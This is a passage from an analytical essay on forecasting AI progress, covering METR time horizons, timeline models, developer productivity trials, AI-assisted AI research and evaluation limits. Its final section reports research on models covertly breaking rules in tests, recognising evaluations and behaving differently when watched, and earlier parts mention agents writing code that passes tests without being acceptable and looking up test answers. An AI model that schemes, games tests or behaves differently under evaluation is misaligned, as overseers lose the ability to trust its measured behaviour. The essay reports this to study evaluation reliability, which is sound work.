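The starting value is a bigger source of error than either. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, the top of its interval, then with a doubling time of 131 days, models would have reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in July 2026. If it was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, they would reach it in November 2027, 16 months later. METR's tasks could not have shown whether any model passed 167 hours last July. The forecast also changes with the starting model. Claude Opus 4.5, at its corrected 4.9 hours, gives September 2027 instead of June 2027, because Claude Opus 4.6 came out above the trend. A forecaster can reduce this error by relying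 less on one model.

### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Pimpale and colleagues ran an early test of such methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They backtested six methods on 38 language models, fitting each method to earlier models and checking its predictions for later ones. They then used a two-step method that predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, and its benchmark score from that rating. They forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The best reported scores had just passed 80% by then, so the forecast was somewhat too high, although the researchers had warned that it might be too low.

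In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back at an argument for expecting a jump in time horizons. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and this might have produced an eight-hour horizon by that month. METR's original figure for GPT-5 was a little over two hours. Progress was faster in 2025 than in 2024, with a doubling time of about 135 days rather than 185, but there was no jump. In this case, the trend was a better guide than a plausible argument for departing from it.

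Progress has also been faster than trends implied. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied less than 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Even at the slowest of METR's three growth rates, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to 38 hours by the end of December.

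Trend forecasts were further off for questions that models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict that time horizons on such questions could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, is probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model scored close to the maximum on the questions, but the model passed the 7 minutes predicted for 2028 more than a year early.

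These cases are too few to establish a record of accuracy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that too few forecasts have resolved to tell how well calibrated the field is. They still recommend time horizons as one of several indicators to watch. Language models largely drafted the review, and people checked it.

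### How the AI Futures Project turns results into dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Its members regularly forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which they define as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In their original model, a forecaster had to choose the 80% time horizon such a system would need and estimate how fast the horizons METR measured were growing.

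In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. They said they did so because they had switched to METR's new task set, added newly measured models, and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also said he had cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

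The two forecasters didn't publish how much each reason contributed, but this can be partly worked out. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or 1.6, doublings, which is about six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the lower requirement explains perhaps a third of the change. Lifland's median moved at least as far, though he didn't lower his requirement. The new doubling time matters more, because with ten doublings still to go, cutting each from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 15 months.

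The new doubling time only partly reflected new evidence about AI. The latest models had stayed on the fast trend, but METR's new tasks had also made the trend steeper for older models, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had re-examined old measurements. Kokotajlo had good reason to lower the required horizon if he had seen Claude Opus 4.6 do better work in practice than its horizon suggested. But if the horizon itself was part of what impressed him, he counted the same result twice.

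By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead had become less satisfied with time horizons. They said it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that forecasters disagreed strongly about whether growth would accelerate. They therefore added coding uplift and revenue as other anchors for the forecast.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If an Automated Coder needed an uplift of 32, the figure in the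 group's full model, the date would be only about four months later. Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift to time horizons because uncertainty about the level an Automated Coder requires affects the forecast much less.

Present uplift, however, is harder to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that it had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but Lifland and colleagues think the employees probably overestimate it. Kokotajlo takes his lower bound of 1.04 from a METR study. If uplift starts at that value and the other numbers stay the same, the Automated Coder is projected for 2030.

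For the revenue method, Lifland and colleagues fit the leading developer's yearly revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. Each forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. They then average the three methods, with most weight on uplift. The medians barely moved, but Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. That agreement deserves less weight than agreement between independent estimates, because one person chose the parameters for all three methods. The group admits that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

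### The November revision

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

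Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They started from METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast.

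This is a large revision to base on a small number of data points, and it depends on the choice of models as much as the time-horizon trend depends on the choice of period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate as before. The steeper line appears only when the unreleased models are included. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with several selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted quite well. Both readings include some acceleration, but a one-time jump gives less reason than a steeper trend to expect superhuman researchers next year.

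*Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the move towards earlier dates but expresses concern that some forecasters have overreacted. It puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It also questions why anyone needed METR's graph to believe what AI companies had been saying for months.

Outsiders can't check the November result, so it also lacks one of the main advantages of METR's earlier series. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Readers can refit the time-horizon trend themselves, but for much of the November report they have to trust METR's judgement and Anthropic's choice of what to release.

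### Whether the trend will bend

Exponential growth always stops eventually, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that it won't stop soon. METR replies that time horizons have shown no sign of slowing. METR does not fit the data to a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, because small changes in the early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

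That is a good reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, the proportional growth rate at horizon H is r(1 − H/K), where r is the initial rate. If horizons were to level off at 120 hours, they would still be growing at 90% of the initial rate when they reached 12 hours, and a doubling time of 131 days would have risen only to 146. That is within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, so the slowdown would not be detectable in the data, even though horizons would never reach the 167 hours of a working month.

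Forecasters have to fill this gap with arguments about causes, some of which suggest slower progress and others faster. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can't grow faster than their total computing power, and progress may slow. But if AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR concluded it was at Anthropic, each generation of models may help produce the next one sooner.

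The time-horizon scale itself may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

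Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may therefore have come from crossing an easy stretch. The crossing can't explain all of the growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes, was already past that stretch. In METR's January figures, horizons doubled about every 113 days between that model and Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster could still reasonably give less weight to the 89-day rate, because it covers the period since 2024, which includes the crossing.

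### Too few long tasks

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. The January task set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

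The defence is that the trend doesn't depend on the newest model, since a forecaster can ignore everything after Claude Opus 4.5 and still have a steep line. This protects the estimate of past growth, but it also means that the chart has provided little evidence since early 2026 of whether the growth continued. A constant error in the human times doesn't change the growth rate, but an error that mainly affects the long tasks does, and METR mostly had to estimate the times for those tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects to the measured times because they come from a very small and biased sample of people.

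METR has also responded by building harder tests. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The results were different for tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

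The new tasks show that METR can extend its series, but they also weaken the case for using one trend as a guide to AI in general. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing that the gap between benchmark horizons and real research work is growing. It relies partly on figures from OpenAI's own staff in *Research acceleration*, where agents' estimated success rate on real four- to eight-hour research tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. By comparison, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete more than half of METR's tasks of that length.

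## The view that results from real work should count most

Some people barely change their expectations when a model sets a benchmark record, but change them a lot when a controlled trial finds that staff finish work sooner with AI, or when a company using it ships more products. They reason that automatically graded tasks leave out unwritten requirements, colleagues' standards, and the time it takes to check a result.

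In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that passing the bar exam shows little about whether a language model can practise law, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They also distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products widely adopted. They expect the whole process to take decades, because organisations and laws change slowly.

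The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accepts that benchmarks are useful for tracking progress but denies that success on them means a model has general intelligence. In May 2026, METR's estimate of a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, an automated summary of his post, Marcus objected that 50% success is a low bar and that METR tests only software tasks. A higher bar would shorten every horizon without necessarily changing the growth rate, so his first objection applies more to what models can do now than to how fast they are improving, while his second applies to both.

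If these critics are right, gains in the workplace should be smaller than gains on benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people have used AI longest and most heavily.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 open-source developers. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, although they could use any tool or none.

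The researchers defined the tasks before randomly choosing which ones would allow AI, because AI can inflate other measures of output. It may write wordier code, or people may split their work into smaller pieces, which would increase the number of lines or changes without more work getting done. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 of them with AI allowed.

| Source of estimate | Effect of AI on completion time | A one-hour task would take |
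|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| The developers, forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The developers, looking back | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Because an effect of almost zero fits the data, the trial is only modest evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence against the forecasts, which all lie far outside the interval.

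The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But they were wrong about what AI contributed, and after weeks of using it they still believed it had saved them time. Anyone who estimates the benefits of AI by asking its users has to allow for a similar error.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its work. The trial was too small to separate these causes, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well speed up work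 on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Developers also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they used AI, so they may have spent some of the extra time doing more than the task required.

METR later measured a 60-minute time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is consistent with the trial, because horizons reflect how long a task takes people who are new to the code. A tool that can do an hour of a newcomer's work may not help someone who would do the same work in ten minutes much. But a reader who saw only the horizon would probably have expected a speed-up, as the experts did.

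### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR began a larger version with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. The ten returning developers finished 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new ones finished 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) found people citing the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people and its interval includes zero, and METR (2026) said the whole experiment gave an unreliable signal.

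The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Others submitted tasks but left them unfinished if the coin toss ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

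Withholding even one task from an experiment can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the experiment finds no effect. However, the 47% exaggerates the benefit if nobody would have spent 20 hours on the tenth task without AI.

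METR now thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and that METR's own estimates are probably too low. It bases this largely on conversations with participants, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, using some assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high.

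The refusals have some value as evidence, because people were turning down paid work on their own projects. But they show what developers expected from AI, and such expectations were badly wrong in the first trial. Developers may also prefer AI because it makes work less tiring, as some in the first trial reported, even when it doesn't speed up the work.

METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop developers from choosing tasks that suit them but would deter even more of those who rely on AI. It could also give everyone the same set tasks, but the first trial was valuable largely because it used real ones. METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of ordinary work, which don't require forbidding AI but provide no randomly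 assigned comparison group.

### A company that set out to double its output

Records of ordinary work can cover far more people over a much longer time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year through AI. The company counted merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer proposes and the team adds to the main program. The average active developer's monthly count rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

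Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, with a rise of about 12% when a developer starts using it and a further 31% or so with accumulated use. In a less strict version of the analysis, developers who had used the tools for nine months produced about twice as much as before.

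The estimate depends heavily on the method. In the basic model, adopting AI raised output by an average of 42% over the following months. Two methods designed for cases where people adopt at different times gave only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate the effect because they treat the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as a general time trend rather than an effect of AI. That is plausible, but the company didn't assign AI at random, so its records aren't enough to tell whether it's true.

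A public target also gives people a reason to produce more pull requests without doing more work. He and his colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting the same work into more pull requests would have made it shrink. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. They couldn't measure how much the extra code was worth.

Checking the code became the new difficulty. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it wouldn't reveal code that becomes hard to maintain in two years.

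The results are also closer to those of METR's first trial than they look from the headline numbers. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an increase that He and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. METR's developers had worked on large, old projects. The company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on it, so He and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for the industry.

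### From written code to released software

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They distinguished tools that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

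| Stage of production | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Economists call the usual explanation the weak-link hypothesis. If a product needs several steps and AI speeds up only some of them, the remaining steps limit the output. How tight the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for AI's output and the human effort that follows, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here only to keep the arithmetic simple), output is

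$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where X is the amount of code and H the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it. With both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling the human effort as well would double the output.

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the extra software. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces they studied. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use, so the results don't show that AI-written code in general goes unused.

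Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, report an even wider gap between the share of code AI writes and the gain in output. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. The share of a company's code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much faster the company is working.

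### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasters care most about AI's effect on work inside the AI laboratories. Anthropic, a leading laboratory, agrees in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is accelerating AI development, and says that this requires evidence from inside the companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research AI performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that no work had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the figures from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic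 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that having AI systems assess AI's work is risky.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If that 26% had once taken 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people must supervise the AI. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of the work that don't speed up limit the overall gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because human code review now holds the company back.

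METR has also tried agents on a real research project, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took them about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500, though it called this estimate very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version. At the human rate, that would cover the cost of an improvement of about 4%. The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, because many researchers have noticed that agents find the easy improvements. The number of improvements that AI finds may therefore be a poor guide to how much it adds to research.

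Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of the whole loop is

$$E=a+bc$$

Here a is the percentage by which the pace of discovery changes when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient. Studies of other industries have found that it is well below 1, because new ideas become harder to find. A 1% gain in efficiency also raises AI capability by c%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the pace of discovery by b%. If the company adds no staff or computing power, progress accelerates when E is above 1 and slows when E is below 1.

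Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that E exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, roughly a year of progress, gains of 9% per point compound to a 3.6-fold increase, and gains of 15% to an 8-fold increase. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but that the effect has been growing and could pass the threshold soon.

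The 9% estimate is weak because it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and METR's first trial found that developers could be wrong even about whether it helped at all. If engineers exaggerate more as the tools improve, the true figure is lower. Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also want laboratories to publish better data, and the paper lists data that would help, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

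The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic in its November investigation is consistent with this estimate, because progress can speed up while E is still below 1. If staff and computing power grow steadily, the simplest version of the model settles at a growth rate proportional to 1/(1 − E). Raising E from 0.5 to 0.75 would double that rate, but progress would still slow down if the inputs stopped growing. The November result is therefore good evidence that AI is helping Anthropic's research, but much weaker evidence that the process can sustain itself.

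Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow capabilities needed for AI research from the broad ones that most paid work requires. Companies might automate much of AI research without much improvement in the broad capabilities. Research would then speed up inside the laboratories without this showing in economic statistics, and anyone who looked only at the laboratories would expect too much change elsewhere.

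### Older models, slow adoption and delays

Critics of this view often object that field evidence describes models that are already out of date. METR's trial ended in June 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the main tools, and by the following February METR was measuring a time horizon 12 times as long. Good trials take months, so this problem will recur. But even if the critics are right, neither benchmark results nor expert opinion in early 2025 correctly predicted how much AI would help experienced developers. Critics should say in advance what a trial of current models would find, because otherwise they could dismiss every disappointing result as outdated. The age of the models also doesn't explain why Demirer and colleagues, whose data extend into 2026, found so much more code than released software.

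Others reply that adoption takes time. He and colleagues point out that the computers firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only after the firms had reorganised their work. A short trial at their software company would have found the 12% gain and missed most of the rest. But models improved during the same months that developers gained experience, so the records can't separate this explanation from the previous one. As a check, He and colleagues tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025 and found one as large as for the real releases. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. If experience does explain the gain, anyone who forecasts output from benchmark scores has to add a delay of many months, and benchmarks provide no estimate of its length.

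A more basic objection is that organisational delay is not a lack of capability. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that artificial general intelligence "is certainly here", yet the world remains much the same. On this view, a model may be able to write a program even if the program then waits three weeks for approval. This is a sound objection to treating weak economic results as proof that models are weak. But anyone who makes it can no longer claim that test scores predict output, which is what an employer or an economist usually wants to know.

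Delay is also harder to separate from capability than the objection assumes. Companies review AI's code partly because agents often write code that passes the tests but that a project's maintainers would not accept. If models made fewer such mistakes, people could safely review less, and the delay would shrink. Some of what looks like organisational delay is therefore caused by unreliable models, and it should count against them in field results.

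The objection is most persuasive for uses that don't depend on an organisation adopting the model. A criminal who uses a model to write attack software doesn't need a colleague's approval or a product launch, and the software has to work only once. Slow adoption by companies gives very little reassurance about such uses, which show up in real outcomes only after they have done damage.

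## The view that a test result shows the least a system can do

Evaluators who test for such dangerous uses read successes and failures differently. A model that writes working attack software during a test has shown that it can, however slowly companies adopt AI. If a model fails, the evaluators learn only that it failed with their prompts and tools in the time they allowed. Someone with better tools might succeed with the same model a month later. OpenAI takes this position in its 2025 system card, the report on tests and safeguards that it published with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs programs. It describes its evaluations there as "a lower bound for potential capabilities".

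The argument is strongest for tasks where one success is enough and an attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked. Suppose a model succeeds on 3% of attempts at such a task. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, but a tester who makes 100 attempts still has about a 5% chance of seeing only failures, so 100 failures don't safely rule out a 3% success rate. Many evaluations allow only a handful of attempts, and by the same 5% standard, five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate of 45%.

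### Weak prompts and tools

Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with a better set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR's finding that on some agent tasks, changing the elicitation altered results much more than changing the model version.

For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing ChatGPT agent on questions about pathogens and molecular biology when the agent's behaviour apparently changed. It stopped running long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and it scored below o3, an older OpenAI model. Judged by those scores alone, the new system would have seemed weaker. But on ten questions that required a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

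Testers can close part of the gap. OpenAI tested a version of the agent trained not to refuse requests, because refusals would have hidden its knowledge. But elicitation can also improve after the test, since a model may stay in use for years while people write better harnesses for it or train it further. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it.

### Larger inference budgets

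A model may also fail a test because it ran out of computing power. Most tests limit the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which developers use to measure how much a model is used. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised that limit far above the usual level. They work mainly at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models.

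The main experiment tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the record of its work grew too long, the harness replaced the older part with a summary. In half the attempts, the harness reported whether each answer was right. In the other half, it only confirmed that the answer had been saved.

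| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

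The two large gains varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate newer models more than older ones, and a trend drawn from such tests would be too flat. McFadyen and colleagues also reused data from 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at that limit, so even these scores are lower bounds.

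A system may be able to do better even when its score stops rising with a larger budget. On HealthBench, a larger budget for a single attempt barely helped, but dividing the same budget among ten fresh attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%.

Somebody still has to find the good answer among the ten. The main results have a similar weakness, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even when the model got no feedback. Counting only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 when it was not. Counting any correct submission suits attack software, because an attacker can see whether it works, but it overstates how much a patient could benefit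 from medical answers they can't check.

A success also proves that a model has an ability only if the model did what the test was meant to require. ChatGPT agent could look up some test answers on the web, and OpenAI warned that this would raise its score without showing the ability being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that the model is trying. Some models recognise that they are being tested, and this can change what they do.

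The best-known measurements come from a project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes tests in which secretly breaking a rule would help a model reach a goal. Training against this behaviour cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. During this training, the share of samples in which o3 explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. In a separate OpenAI training run, meant only to improve capabilities, that share rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Further experiments with o3 showed that reasoning about being evaluated makes covert actions less likely.

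o3 may therefore have behaved better partly because it suspected a test, but the suspicions it wrote down can explain only part of the improvement. Suppose o3 would have acted covertly in all of the 4.5% of samples if it had not suspected a test. The rate after training would then have been 4.9%, still far below 13%. Any further effect of test awareness would have to come from awareness that o3 didn't write down.

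Later figures don't form a clear trend. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this kind of reasoning increased during training for capabilities in OpenAI's o3 and newer models. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models showed explicit awareness in fewer than 5% of samples under every condition. Awareness probably depends heavily on how artificial a test looks, and these projects used very different tests.

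If models rarely mention that they are being tested, that is also only weak evidence that they don't notice. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few explicit mentions in its tests but considers it likely that models are sometimes aware without writing it down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that leading models, when asked, can distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use with accuracy well above chance.

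Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the o3 result with that of Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that explicit awareness had little effect on how open-weight models behaved on benchmarks. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that awareness made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests.

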